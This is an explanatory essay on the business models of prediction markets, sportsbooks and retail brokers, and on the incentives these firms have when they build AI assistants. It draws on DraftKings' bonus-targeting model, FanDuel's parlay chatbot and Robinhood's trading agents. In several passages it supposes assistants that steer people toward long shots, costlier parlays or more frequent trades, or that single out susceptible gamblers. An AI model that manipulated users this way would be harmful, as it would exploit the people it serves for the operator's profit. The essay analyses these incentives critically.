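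The newsletter objects that a prediction market creates no wealth for its customers to share. A company's shareholders can all get richer if the company grows, but every dollar someone wins on a Kalshi contract is a dollar someone else loses. After fees, customers as a group lose what the exchange collects. If the exchange takes F in fees and professional market makers take M in profit, all other customers together lose F + M. The newsletter puts Kalshi's fees at roughly $100 million a month. It compares the exchange to a poker room, where the house takes a cut of every pot and the professionals stay only as long as weaker players keep playing.

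There is some evidence for the M as well as the F. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that customers bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly settle as "no". Makers' gains from this habit cover their losses to better-informed traders. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) gives rough estimates for about $7.1 billion of parlay bets since September 2025. If these are right, bettors lost about $1.50 on the bets themselves for every $1 they generated in fees, and losses and fees together came to about 14% of the money wagered.

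The critics are right that Kalshi's business depends on customers who lose on average. But that doesn't mean Kalshi earns more whenever a particular customer does worse. A bookmaker that persuades a customer to take bad odds keeps the gain, whereas on an exchange the gain goes to whoever offered those odds. Mansour's claim is therefore true of a single trade between two outside customers, but misleading as a description of the whole business.

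Bettors get something in return for some of those losses, such as insurance against an event or an evening's entertainment. How Gambling Works accepts that betting for entertainment can be like buying a cinema ticket, and objects mainly to companies that market such bets as investments. The newsletter first claimed that skilled traders mostly act as makers, because the taker's fee wipes out an edge of a cent or two, but later added that other people had told the author the split was less extreme.

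### When the exchange has a stake in the result

Mansour's claim fails if the exchange owns one of the traders. Kalshi has an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, that posts offers on its markets. Suppose a customer pays 52 cents each for 100 contracts worth 50 cents each. If an outside firm made the offer, Kalshi earns $2.19 in fees and the firm keeps the $2 overcharge, less its fee. If Kalshi Trading made the offer, Kalshi and its affiliate together expect to earn $3.75 from the customer's $1.75 fee and the $2 overcharge, which gives them a reason to let the customer overpay.

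In November 2025 Crystal Pelayo and six other customers sued Kalshi and its affiliates in a federal court in New York (*Complaint—Class Action*, 2025). According to Front Office Sports, their central allegation is that people who think they are betting against each other are often betting against Kalshi itself. Luana Lopes Lara, who founded the company with Mansour, replied that the trading arm was "not profitable" and had traded about $310 million on sports in the previous month (O'Boyle, *Kalshi Co-Founder Says In-House Trading Arm ‘Not Profitable’*, 2025). Her answer is plausible, since an exchange may accept losses on an affiliate so that customers always find an offer. But it confirms that the affiliate takes the other side of customers' bets, and the affiliate could become profitable later.

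The case has moved slowly, and the claim that Kalshi misled its customers remains an allegation. In February 2026 the court combined three suits as In re Kalshi Sports Prediction Market Litigation. A fourth, which also names the trading firm Susquehanna, was due to join them under a *Stipulation to Consolidate Actions and Set Scheduling Deadlines* (2026), which gave both sides until 25 June to argue whether customers must take their claims to private arbitration instead of court. A judge sent another such suit to the same court in April, according to *Illinois Judge Sends Kalshi Gambling Suit To New York* (Perera, 2026). The plaintiffs' law firm still describes the case as a "proposed" class action on its page *Kalshi “Prediction Market” Unfair Practices Litigation*. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) has separately sued Kalshi and alleges that the company wholly owns Kalshi Trading.

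Outside market makers can also bring back some of a bookmaker's practices. To trade a parlay on Kalshi, a customer requests prices from market makers. How Gambling Works reports that the makers can see who is asking and may choose not to reply. Although Kalshi has restricted nobody, a skilled customer whose requests go unanswered is in much the same position as one whom a bookmaker has limited, and may not know it.

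Betfair charges its most successful customers extra. According to Whelan in September 2025, it takes 20% of a customer's annual net winnings between £25,000 and £100,000, and 40% of anything above that. Someone with net winnings of £150,000 would owe £35,000. Rival exchanges have no such charge, but Betfair handles about 90% of the trade, and many successful gamblers stay because it is easier to place large bets there.

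The charge gives Betfair a direct interest in customers' results, but unlike a bookmaker, it earns more when a big winner wins more. The winnings come from other customers, and Betfair also earns more when they go to fewer people. Ten people who each make £20,000 in a year owe nothing extra, while one person who makes £200,000 owes £55,000.

### What an exchange would want from an AI assistant

An operator that earns its money from fees would want its assistant to produce more trades, whether or not they are good. This leaves more room for honest advice than a bookmaker has. A customer might deposit $500 on Kalshi and keep buying 100 contracts at a time on events with an even chance. At a fair price of 50 cents, the customer loses an average of $1.75 per purchase, so the money lasts for about 286 purchases and Kalshi receives all of it in fees. If makers charge 52 cents instead, the average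 loss is $3.75 and the money runs out after about 133 purchases. Kalshi then receives roughly $233, and the makers get the other $267.

If no affiliate traded against its customers, Kalshi would benefit from offering an assistant that judges probabilities accurately and warns people against trading at bad prices. But it would earn nothing if the assistant told this customer to keep the $500.

Fees can also make some trades more profitable for the exchange than others. Kalshi's formula brings in nine times as much per dollar staked at 10 cents as at 90 cents. Betfair's commission also takes more from bets on long shots. At fair odds, backers pay an average of about 1.8p for each £1 they stake on a 10% chance and 0.2p for each £1 on a 90% chance. If a developer trained an assistant to maximise fees from people with a fixed budget, it could learn to recommend long shots, the bets on which takers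 have lost most.

Training on volume could be even worse. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that Kalshi's customers traded a record $3.01 billion on one Saturday in September 2026. Long-shot parlays made up 38% of that total on only $4.1 million of stakes, evidently because volume counts what contracts could pay out rather than what people paid for them. At the standard rate, those stakes would have brought in less than $300,000 of the day's $18.2 million in fees. Training an assistant on volume would therefore strongly reward it for selling very unlikely parlays, even though they earn Kalshi little.

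Kalshi already pays customers to trade. *Kalshi Files a Deposit and Trading Rewards Programme* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a two-year scheme that matches deposits and trading with bonus credits worth up to $5,000 per customer, and can target people who have stopped using their accounts. Days later, Kalshi filed to end a separate scheme that rewarded trading volume, and the filing gave no reason, according to *Kalshi to End Volume Rewards* (BigGo Finance, 2026). At the time, regulators were examining more than $5 billion of repetitive trades in contracts on the cryptocurrency ether. Kalshi denied that anyone was trading with themselves to inflate volume, and said it pays firms to keep offers open.

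An assistant could bring lapsed customers back for less than a bonus costs by messaging each of them about a team or an election they care about. It could also discourage customers from posting offers and waiting for someone to accept them. A customer who posts an offer for 100 contracts at 50 cents, instead of accepting an existing one, saves $1.31 in fees and may get a better price. Kalshi still collects its $2.19 if somebody accepts the offer, but nothing if nobody does.

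## Sportsbooks that use AI to choose offers and suggest bets

A bonus costs a sportsbook money, so the company profits most by sending it to people who will lose more because they received it. On 19 September 2026, The New York Times reported that DraftKings had used machine learning to find these people. The investigation drew on interviews with about 40 former employees and on internal research and messages, according to a Taiwanese news report by 方 (2026), *運動博彩AI應用惹議 麻州監管機構啟動全面評估*.

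### How DraftKings scored its casino customers

Tupikova (2026), in *NYT*, describes a 2023 model that estimated how much money each of DraftKings' online casino players would lose for every promotion they received. Players with the highest estimates got more bonuses. Jayden Butts, a data analyst at the company, was responsible for testing the model on real customers. He told the Times that it was meant to answer one question, "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" If the answer was yes, he said, "open the floodgates". Each week the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score that staff called "elasticity". *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026), from the sports site Defector, reports that DraftKings marked people with below-average scores for fewer incentives.

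In economics, elasticity measures how strongly one thing responds to another, such as sales to a cut in price. A simple version of the casino's score would be

score = (expected loss with the bonus − expected loss without it) / cost of the bonus

A score above 1 means that the bonus earns the casino more than it costs. In an invented example, a casino has three customers and a weekly bonus that costs it $20.

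| Customer | Expected loss without the bonus | Expected loss with it | Extra loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10 | $15 | $5 | 0.25 |
| Ben | $100 | $105 | $5 | 0.25 |
| Carl | $30 | $110 | $80 | 4 |

If the casino sends the bonus to all three, it spends $60 to gain $90, a profit of $30. If it sends the bonus only to Carl, it makes twice that profit, because it spends $20 to gain $80. Ben loses the most money in an ordinary week but gets no bonus, because he would lose nearly as much without one. The casino therefore uses the score to find the people whose losses a bonus can increase, who may not be the biggest losers.

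On a slot machine that keeps 5% of stakes, Carl would have to bet an extra $1,600 to lose an extra $80 on average. Few people would bet that much after a $20 bonus unless they kept playing long after the bonus had gone, and perhaps deposited more money to win back their losses. Chasing losses and struggling to stop are both familiar signs of a gambling problem. Repeated deposits or larger bets after a loss would help a model predict Carl's response, so it could learn to give people like him high scores even if nobody had told it which customers had a problem. A chatbot trained on its users' approval can learn to single out susceptible people in much the same way.

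The effect can be large even when the score is a poor test for problem gambling. Suppose 5% of customers have a gambling problem, and 40% of them respond to bonuses as strongly as Carl does, compared with 5% of everyone else. People with a problem would then make up about 30% of those who get the bonuses, six times their share of all customers, though most recipients would still have no problem. The true figures for DraftKings' customers could be higher or lower.

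A company could reduce this risk by taking anyone with warning signs off the list before it sends the bonuses. Two former employees told the Times they had warned that such targeting could exploit problem gamblers, and had been told not to add any protections. In the example, leaving Carl out would cost the casino its whole $60 profit.

Defector notes that DraftKings makes a third of its revenue from online casino games, although it can offer them in only a fraction of the places where it takes bets. Skill also makes no difference in slots, so a casino can encourage someone to play more without the risk a sportsbook takes that the person is a skilled bettor.

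### The harm model that DraftKings shelved

Another DraftKings team used customer data to predict who might develop a gambling problem. One of its members, Jake Shannin, told the Times that even simple rules could beat guesswork at predicting which customers would later need an intervention. In early 2025 the team prepared to show its model to company officials, including Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer, but the meeting was cancelled on the day it was due to take place. According to two former employees, DraftKings also shelved two other attempts to build a similar model.

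Kalani told the Times that the company's leaders had jointly decided against trying to predict problem gambling. "We evaluated that it wasn't evidence-based," she said, calling the existing system a "better methodology".

Her objection has some force, because a prediction can be much better than guessing and still usually be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 customers will need an intervention, and a model flags 600 of them along with 5% of everyone else. That makes 5,550 people, of whom only 11% will need help. This is eleven times better than picking at random, but a company that closed all 5,550 accounts would shut out about 4,950 people by mistake.

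Withholding a bonus is a much milder step. Someone flagged by mistake misses a $20 offer, which is small compared with what a correctly flagged customer might otherwise lose in a night. A model with many false alarms could be good enough for that purpose, and DraftKings could have tested it on real customers, as it did with the elasticity score. The company was willing to act on an uncertain prediction about who would lose more, so uncertainty alone seems a weak reason not to act on a prediction about who would come to harm.

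Other gambling companies already use predictions of this kind. InGame's *AI Seeks High-Value Players Sportsbooks Need, High-Risk Who Might Need Help* describes Mindway AI's GameScanner, which tracks 92 days of play and gives each player a risk score of up to 100. Phil Sherwood, the director of responsible gambling at the fantasy-sports company PrizePicks, said the company stops sending marketing to players who reach its internal risk threshold. An analyst at the online casino Casumo said some warning signs appear within a customer's first day. These people were describing their own products and policies, so their accounts don't establish that the scores reduce harm, but they do make it harder to argue that the technology isn't ready to use.

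DraftKings' existing system may still be better than the one it shelved. The company says it follows New Jersey's thresholds for identifying at-risk customers, such as depositing more than $10,000 within a set period (Pearson, 2026, *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction*). A fixed threshold is easy to explain and audit, but it flags customers only after they have deposited the money, and $10,000 is usually a much larger share of a student's income than a surgeon's. To find out which system is better, DraftKings would have to run both on the same customers and compare how many at-risk people each identified, how early, and with how many false alarms.

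Stephen Aupy, Mindway AI's business development manager, argued that models that detect harmful gambling don't conflict with profit because they help companies keep their players for longer. That is true of customers who would otherwise lose everything quickly and leave. The argument is weaker for customers who have a gambling problem but keep coming back, because an intervention that worked would reduce the company's income from them.

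### DraftKings' defence

DraftKings denies that its marketing is unfair or that it targets customers improperly. Kalani told the Times that the tools its former employees described are no different from those other companies use to attract customers. She also said that "customers who are betting within their means" are betting for fun. In an interview with the Minnesota Alliance on Problem Gambling (MNAPG), the company said that it donates annually to 35 state councils on problem gambling. MNAPG had used some of that money to develop training for casino staff.

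A supermarket that sends coupons only to shoppers who will spend more because of them is making the same calculation as the casino. Paul Brodeur, a member of the Massachusetts Gaming Commission, found the Times report disturbing but also pointed out that businesses use this kind of technology throughout retail. A shopper who spends an extra $80, though, knows the price in advance and takes home $80 worth of groceries. The casino's extra $80 consists entirely of Carl's losses, and when he accepted the bonus he couldn't have known how much he would lose.

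Kalani's answer is that Carl takes home an enjoyable evening. This is often a fair description of gambling, since many people set aside money for it and don't regret losing it. If Carl would happily pay $80 for the extra hours of play, the bonus did him no harm, but if he wakes up and thinks the evening was worth $30, he is $50 worse off. His elasticity score is 4 in both cases, because it counts the money he lost and not his enjoyment. A company that sold entertainment and wanted to know which customers it was serving well would need another measure, such as asking people in advance how much they were willing to lose and checking how many lost more.

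Kalani's entertainment argument covers only people who bet within their means, whereas her critics are worried about people who don't. DraftKings needs to be able to tell which group a customer belongs to before it can rely on her argument for that customer, and the model it shelved was an attempt to do this.

Joe Maloney, president of the Sports Betting Alliance, an industry group, told CBS News that problem gamblers are rare. They could still account for a large part of the industry's income. If 3% of customers each lose twenty times as much as each of the others, they supply 38% of the revenue. Maloney also pointed to the limits that customers can set on their own bets and deposits. Those limits help people who recognize their problem and want to act on it, but they do little for someone chasing a loss.

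Defector objects that a phone offers none of the company that makes a casino fun. This is a weaker point, since plenty of people enjoy playing games alone. Neither side has measured how much bettors enjoy it relative to what they lose.

### A reporter's losing streak, and the accounts of FanDuel

Jake Pearson, a reporter at the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, tested the safeguards by betting on DraftKings and FanDuel as if he had lost control. He spent ten weeks and more than $20,000 on the test, according to *Inside Our $22K Sports Betting Experiment* (Pearson, Riordan Seville and Sussman, 2026). One week in, he lost $1,800 on basketball in a night by chasing his losses with bigger bets. The next day, DraftKings invited him to try out for its VIP programme.

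*I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026) describes ten weeks of betting by one of its writers. He had lost thousands of dollars in a week before DraftKings sent him his first responsible-gambling message. The company sent it because the law required it to, not because of how he was betting. He clicked "I Understand" and carried on. He later placed 64 bets on tennis in two hours, and a promotion for more tennis bets arrived while he was still playing. In one weekend he played 500 rounds of blackjack, about half of all the bets he made in the ten weeks. Promotions kept encouraging him to bet even after he had signed up for tools meant to slow him down.

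A single account can show that the safeguard failed for weeks while a tester was trying to trigger it, but not how often it fails. Even if DraftKings caught nine out of ten people who bet like this, one tester in ten would still slip through. The timing of the invitation also doesn't prove that DraftKings sent it because he had lost. He had also bet a great deal, and a customer who had staked the same sums and won might have received the same email. Separating the two explanations would require comparing many accounts with matching bets, some ahead and some behind.

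Former employees can fill some of these gaps because they know what a system was built to do and what managers said about it. About 40 of them spoke to the Times, which also had documents to check their accounts against. But their knowledge stops when they leave, and some may have been unhappy with the company. They can also describe a model's purpose better than how much harm it did. The most reliable claims are the ones DraftKings confirmed. Kalani agreed that the company had decided against predicting problem gambling, and she defended its marketing tools as normal without denying that they existed.

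The evidence about FanDuel is thinner. A former employee told CBS News in September 2026 that the company had used customer data to find people taking a break from gambling and entice them back. He also said it did not cut off problem gamblers, and recalled colleagues saying "we don't want to slow them down from placing a bet". This is one man's recollection, but members of Congress had already raised the same concern in August, when they asked FanDuel in a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) whether it ever aimed VIP promotions at bettors who were on a losing streak or seemed to be cutting back.

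FanDuel (2026) told Congress that it gives every customer the same tools, and that few if any mobile apps offer more information about spending or more help managing time and money. Like the limits Maloney described, these tools depend on customers choosing to use them.

CBS also featured a customer in Virginia who bet up to $120,000 a year on a salary of $97,000 and compared gambling to "crack in the '80s". FanDuel then suspended his account, according to *FanDuel Suspends a Customer* (Tupikova, 2026), and the timing suggests that the television report prompted it to act. His bets could exceed his salary because a bettor can stake the same money many times. Americans lost nearly $17 billion of the nearly $167 billion they bet on sports in 2025, or about 10%. At that rate, he would have lost about $12,000 on $120,000 of bets, a serious loss equal to an eighth of his salary before tax.

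In October, CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026) reported that betting companies gave lavish perks to people who were losing large sums. The Massachusetts data on VIPs and stake factors are consistent with this.

### Why a sportsbook's assistant might suggest parlays

A sportsbook can also influence which bets people choose, and FanDuel can do this through AceAI, its chatbot for building parlays. *Sports Betting Goes Agentic* gives the example of a parlay that pays only if Argentina wins a football match and Lionel Messi scores in it. FanDuel can expect to keep a larger share of the money staked on parlays than on single bets.

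On a standard point-spread bet, the bookmaker expects to keep 4.5% of the stake. If it prices a parlay by multiplying the odds of the separate parts, and the results have nothing to do with each other, the share it expects to keep is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

where m is the margin on each part and n is the number of parts. For a $10 bet in which each part has an even chance of winning, the figures are:

| Parts | Chance of winning | Fair payout | Actual payout | Average loss |
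|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20 | $19.09 | $0.45 |
| 2 | 25% | $40 | $36.45 | $0.89 |
| 3 | 12.5% | $80 | $69.58 | $1.30 |
| 4 | 6.3% | $160 | $132.83 | $1.70 |
| 5 | 3.1% | $320 | $253.59 | $2.08 |

The margin grows because a parlay works like betting on one game and then putting the whole payout on the next, for as long as the customer keeps winning. In a three-part parlay, a customer who stakes $10 on the first game has an average of $9.55 to stake on the second and $9.11 on the third. The three bets total nearly $29, and the bookmaker keeps 4.5% of that.

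A $10 three-part parlay loses $1.30 on average, slightly less than the $1.36 lost on three separate $10 bets, so anyone who would otherwise have made all three bets is no worse off. But a customer who wanted to put $10 on a single game is worse off if an assistant talks them into adding two more. Their average loss almost triples, from 45 cents to $1.30, on the same $10 stake. Some will think a chance at $69.58 is worth the extra 85 cents. Parlays are probably one reason why American bettors lose about 10% of what they stake on sports, more than twice the margin on a standard bet.

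Bets like the Argentina example are harder for a customer to judge because the two parts are connected. Suppose Argentina has a 60% chance of winning and Messi has a 40% chance of scoring. Multiplying these gives 24%. But Messi is more likely to score in a match that Argentina wins. If he scores in half of those matches, the chance that both things happen is 30%.

A bookmaker that multiplied the odds would pay far too much, so it has to price the combination separately. The fair payout on $10 would be $33.33. If the app offers $28, the customer loses 16% on average, but can't tell this from the odds on the two parts. They would need a good estimate of how often Messi scores when Argentina wins, which an assistant with the bookmaker's data could supply.

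Adding parts to a parlay can hurt the company if customers win so rarely that they give up, a risk that Flutter's managers described to investors when the company's margins were high. A customer who bets on five-part parlays wins about once in 32 tries. An assistant trained to maximise long-term income might therefore suggest parlays with two or three parts, which win more often. These would cost the customer less than five-part parlays but more than single bets.

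*Sports Betting Goes Agentic* describes what AceAI builds but gives no record of the bets it actually suggests, so the case against AceAI rests on FanDuel's incentive, not on observed advice. A researcher could test that case fairly easily by asking for a bet on the same game from many accounts and recording the number of parts in each suggestion, the size of the margin, and whether the assistant ever recommended not betting. If accounts that had just lost heavily got longer parlays than accounts with no losses, that would be strong evidence that AceAI was exploiting its users. An assistant designed to serve the bettor could display the average loss beside each suggestion, which would take one line of text and probably reduce sales.

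An assistant could also combine the two techniques, using an elasticity score to decide who gets an offer and a conversation to decide which bet to attach to it. Nothing in the accounts of either company suggests that it has done this, though both would have a financial reason to try.

### What regulators and courts have done since

Massachusetts, where DraftKings has its headquarters, was the first state to act. Five days after the Times report appeared, the chair of its gaming commission, Jordan Maynard, told staff to question DraftKings about the details. Staff will also survey how every licensed sportsbook in the state uses AI, according to *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026). The agency had already commissioned the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, in November 2025 to study AI in gambling, including its use in marketing and in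 tools to protect players. Brodeur said that Massachusetts was one of the few states, perhaps the only one, whose gambling rules mention AI. Maine has no such rule and is monitoring the technology, according to *Maine Has No Rule on AI in Gambling* (Tupikova, 2026).

Customers have also filed a proposed class action against DraftKings in federal court in Boston. They allege that the company uses AI to identify vulnerable gamblers who tend to lose, then sends them promotions to make them bet more, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. A court has not yet ruled on these allegations. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand documents, those documents could show how DraftKings calculated its scores and who received the bonuses.

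New York, the country's largest sports betting market, went furthest towards restricting AI. On 9 October 2026 its gaming commission formally proposed two rules. One would require sportsbooks to use thresholds like New Jersey's to identify customers at risk, and to check in with them. The other would bar companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers. The commission's chair, Brian O'Dwyer, said the industry was "on notice" to solve the problem itself, but a leading advocate for reform dismissed the rules as "the appearance of reform", Pearson reports.

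The AI rule would clearly apply to a model like the one Butts tested, but its effects would depend on the wording. A company could send a bonus to anyone who had made three deposits in a week, which might reach many of the same people without any AI. A ban on customised wagers might cover AceAI, which builds bets to order. It could also stop a company from using a risk score to withhold bonuses, as PrizePicks does with its marketing, unless the rule made an exception for protecting customers. A ban on offers that increase with a customer's expected losses, whatever the method, would address the problem more directly, but it would be harder to enforce because the regulator would need to see the data behind each offer.

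Pearson (2026) reports in *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* that two other states have taken narrower steps. On 15 October, Louisiana's gaming board put off renewing DraftKings' five-year licence and gave the company a four-month permit while investigators look into the reports. Ohio's regulators proposed limits on when betting apps can advertise to people who have signed up for responsible-gambling tools, which would address the promotions that Pearson kept receiving.

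Three Democratic members of Congress also wrote to sports betting companies asking how they run their VIP programmes. DraftKings had replied by 9 November. It denied that it targets people who are likely to lose, but withheld its loss and revenue figures (Tupikova, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*, 2026). Figures broken down by customer would show how much of its income comes from the heaviest losers, and whether they also receive the most bonuses.

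## Brokers whose AI assistants advise their own trading customers

A retail broker places trades for members of the public, and an AI assistant in its app can influence what they buy and how often. Whether the broker gains from bad advice depends on how it earns money from each trade.

Some brokers take the other side of their customers' trades, as a bookmaker does with bets. This is common with contracts for difference (CFDs), which are leveraged bets on a price. A customer might deposit €1,000 and take a €20,000 position on a share index without owning any shares. If the index falls 2%, the customer loses €400, or 40% of the deposit. The broker gains that €400 unless it has made a matching trade with someone else.

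Other brokers sell the order to a trading firm, an arrangement called payment for order flow. Suppose buyers on the stock exchange are offering $20.00 for a share and sellers are asking $20.04. A customer orders 100 shares, and the trading firm supplies them at $20.03, which saves the customer $1 compared with the exchange. If the shares are worth $20.02, the firm makes $1 and might pay the broker 40 cents of it. Trading firms want these orders because small investors rarely know anything that the firms don't, so the risk of adverse selection is low. The broker has no stake in whether the shares later rise or fall, but it has a conflict of interest over the price, because the 40 cents could have gone towards lowering the customer's price to $20.026 a share.

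A broker can also charge a commission. To apply the profit test to all three, suppose a customer makes 100 trades a year and loses 3,000 on them before fees. An assistant could help by improving the trades or by talking the customer out of most of them.

| How the broker earns | 100 trades, losing 3,000 | 100 better trades, losing 500 | 10 trades, losing 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the other side | 3,000 | 500 | 50 |
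| Sells each order for 1 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Charges a commission of 2 per trade | 200 | 200 | 20 |

Only the broker that takes the other side of its customers' trades earns less when they make better trades. The other two may earn more, since a customer who loses money slowly can keep trading longer. But all three earn less when customers trade less, and trading less is often the best advice. Most people who actively trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026).

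### How a broker sorts its customers

A CFD broker can keep a customer's bet or pass it on by taking the same position with a bank or a larger trading firm. If the customer wins, the broker collects what it owes them from that bank or firm. Brokers call the trades they keep the B-book and the trades they pass on the A-book.

Suppose a broker charges customers €3 a trade through its prices and pays a bank €1 to hedge. Its average income per trade would then be:

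| Customer's average result, after charges | Broker keeps the trade | Broker passes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Loses €12 | +€12 | +€2 |
| Gains €12 | −€12 | +€2 |

The broker earns the most by keeping losing customers' trades and passing along winning customers' trades. To tell them apart, it can look at past profits, trade size, holding time, and whether prices tend to move in the customer's favor soon after a trade. This last measure is much like closing line value in betting. Since most retail customers lose, a broker can expect to profit from keeping a new customer's trades until it sees from their record that they are likely to win. It can also offset customers' opposing trades against each other and hedge only the remainder.

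A bookmaker usually cuts the stakes of skilled customers. The broker can let a skilled customer trade at full size and still earn €2 each time, because it can make the same trade with banks, which trade currencies and share indices in huge amounts at prices close to the broker's own. A bookmaker could try to place the same bet with other bookmakers, but they may limit it too, and their odds may be no better than those it gave its customer.

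Hedging also limits how much a broker can lose by offering a good assistant. If the assistant gradually improves the losing customer's results, the broker's income falls from €12 a trade to €2. The broker can then pass the trades on, and any further improvement costs it nothing. It therefore has a reason to want its ordinary customers to stay bad at trading, but no reason to drive away those who become good. Hedging protects the broker only if it notices the improvement in time. If an assistant gave thousands of customers the same good tip on the same morning, their bets would no longer cancel out, and a broker that had passed none of them on could lose heavily.

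Outsiders can rarely see which trades a broker keeps. The customer's results don't reveal it either, because a customer who loses €12 a trade loses the same amount whether the money goes to the broker or to a bank.

### Loss rates in Europe, and the warnings that followed

ESMA (2018), the European Union's securities regulator, reported on 27 March that 74–89% of retail accounts trading contracts for difference (CFDs) typically lost money, with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client. It based these figures on data from national regulators in several countries. ESMA also objected to an "embedded conflict of interest" between providers and clients in binary options, which are bets that pay a fixed sum if a price meets some condition.

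Financial Institutions News (2018) reported that ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail customers from 2 July 2018 and restricted CFDs from 1 August. CFD brokers had to limit leverage, close positions when a customer's funds ran low, and ensure that no customer could lose more than their account held. They also had to stop offering incentives to trade, which would rule out bonuses like those DraftKings sent its casino customers.

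Brokers' marketing also had to carry a warning giving the percentage of the broker's retail accounts that lost money in the previous 12 months, according to Mondaq's *CFDS And Retail Clients 3 Month Restriction On Marketing Distribution And Sale*. ESMA's measures were temporary, and it later let the CFD restriction lapse because most national regulators had adopted permanent rules at least as strict. Euromoney names Poland as the notable exception because it allowed "experienced" customers leverage of up to 100 to 1, at which a 1% move against the customer wipes out the deposit.

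In Poland, 72.2% of retail customers lost money in 2025, up from 70.6% in 2024, according to WBJ's *most customers lose on forex, but earners have higher profits*. Finance Magnates' *Poland's Forex and CFD Trader Pool Climbs 50% in 2025* reports that the number of active customers rose by about half to roughly 370,000, and that their combined losses reached a record 2.68 billion zlotys. Of these customers, 102,919 ended the year in profit, so the rest lost about 10,000 zlotys each on average. WBJ gives a lower average loss of 5,200 zlotys, apparently because it divides the net loss among all customers, including those who made money.

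That average had been 6,500 zlotys in 2024, so it improved by a fifth in 2025 even though the share of losing customers rose. A warning that gives only the share would have made 2025 look slightly worse. It would also be the same whether a broker's losing customers each lost €50 or €5,000. Poland's loss rates are a little below ESMA's range from 2018, but the figures cover different countries and products, so they can't show whether the warnings work.

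The limits on leverage and losses have more measurable effects. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, estimates that without the retail protections, almost 400,000 more CFD customers a year could lose more than they put in. It also found brokers using high-pressure tactics to get customers to declare themselves professionals, which removes those protections. A chatbot could pressure customers in the same way at very little cost, for instance by explaining how to apply for professional status whenever a customer complained about a leverage limit.

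Regulators elsewhere have found losses on a similar scale. The Australian regulator ASIC's *Risky business* (2026) reports that 133,674 retail clients lost money on CFDs in the 2023–24 financial year. A sector-wide review secured the return of more than A$39 million to investors. In December 2026, France reportedly extended its CFD rules to crypto perpetual futures, which are leveraged bets on a cryptocurrency's price with no end date (LeapRate, *AMF extends retail CFD rules to crypto perpetuals*, 2026).

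### What the assistants do

Robinhood, a large American trading app, sells its customers' orders to trading firms. American brokers must publish regular reports on where they send orders and what they receive for them. The latest report in Robinhood's *Disclosure Library* is dated 30 October 2026. The company's AI assistant, Cortex, is available only to subscribers to Robinhood Gold, which costs $5 a month. Cortex answers questions about a customer's portfolio, finds stocks that meet given criteria and fills in orders. Robinhood says Cortex can't recommend buying or selling, predict prices or submit a trade by itself.

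Robinhood (2026) states in its February 2026 terms for Cortex, which it revised in July, that nothing Cortex produces is investment advice or a recommendation, and that customers must check everything themselves. Under these terms, Cortex can handle one order per conversation and doesn't support options (contracts to buy or sell something later at a set price). When a customer opens it, Cortex may show news and the day's gains and losses, refreshed several times a day. Some of the news may come from Sherwood Media, which belongs to the same group of companies as Robinhood.

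Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents on 29 September as software that can "trade on your behalf around the clock". The customer puts money in a separate account, chooses a model and sets limits. By default, the customer must approve every trade, but they can turn this setting off. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, whereas the announcement said eligible US customers would get it "soon". One OpenAI model is free until the end of the year, and customers pay for the others based on use. They can also subscribe to data services for $5 to $30 a month, the most expensive of which helps them find options trades.

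Since May 2026, Robinhood has also let customers connect their own agents. Customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for these agents by early July, according to The Information, and over 150,000 by late September. Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day. But Robinhood's announcement gives that number for uses of its tools, which include looking up data, so the number of trades could be far smaller.

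eToro, a trading platform that sells CFDs outside the United States, has built its new app around an assistant called Tori. It explores markets and analyses portfolios, and eToro's *Tori* describes its answers as "for informational purposes only". When it relaunched Tori, eToro described the assistant as "proactive", meaning that it now brings market news to customers without waiting for a question. Customers can also build trading agents or copy existing ones, which trade in separate sub-accounts, as Bacudo (2026), in *eToro launches AI app Tori in major investing redesign*, reports. The terms for American customers, published by eToro (2025), put the use of its AI "solely at your own risk". If eToro keeps a CFD trade, it gains from bad advice on that trade. If it hedges, it earns only its charges.

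The assistant in Revolut, a banking app that also offers investing, can use a customer's holdings and past transactions. Revolut's *Terms & Policies* disclaims any investment advice.

### An incentive to steer, but no documented steering

None of these companies' terms, announcements or press coverage describes an assistant steering a customer towards a trade because the broker would earn more from it. The case against the assistants is based on how the brokers make money.

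That incentive is fairly strong at Robinhood, which profits when customers trade more. Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, introduced the agents by saying that "markets don't work without traders". Cortex can increase trading without recommending anything. If it opens by telling customers that their largest holding has dropped 6% and offers to fill in an order, some will sell who would not otherwise have traded that day.

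Some features of Cortex suggest that Robinhood didn't design it purely to increase orders. If it had, Cortex would probably take more than one order per conversation, and would certainly handle options if trading firms paid more for them. The subscription also gives Robinhood a reason to keep customers satisfied, though $5 a month may be small compared with the revenue from a very active trader.

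Agents have fewer of these checks. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an early version, let automatic tasks place trades as often as once a minute. That version could also trade options. Customers write the strategy, so a burst of trades may be what they asked for. But a company could get more orders by suggesting example strategies that trade often, such as one that trades every morning instead of one that buys an index fund every month.

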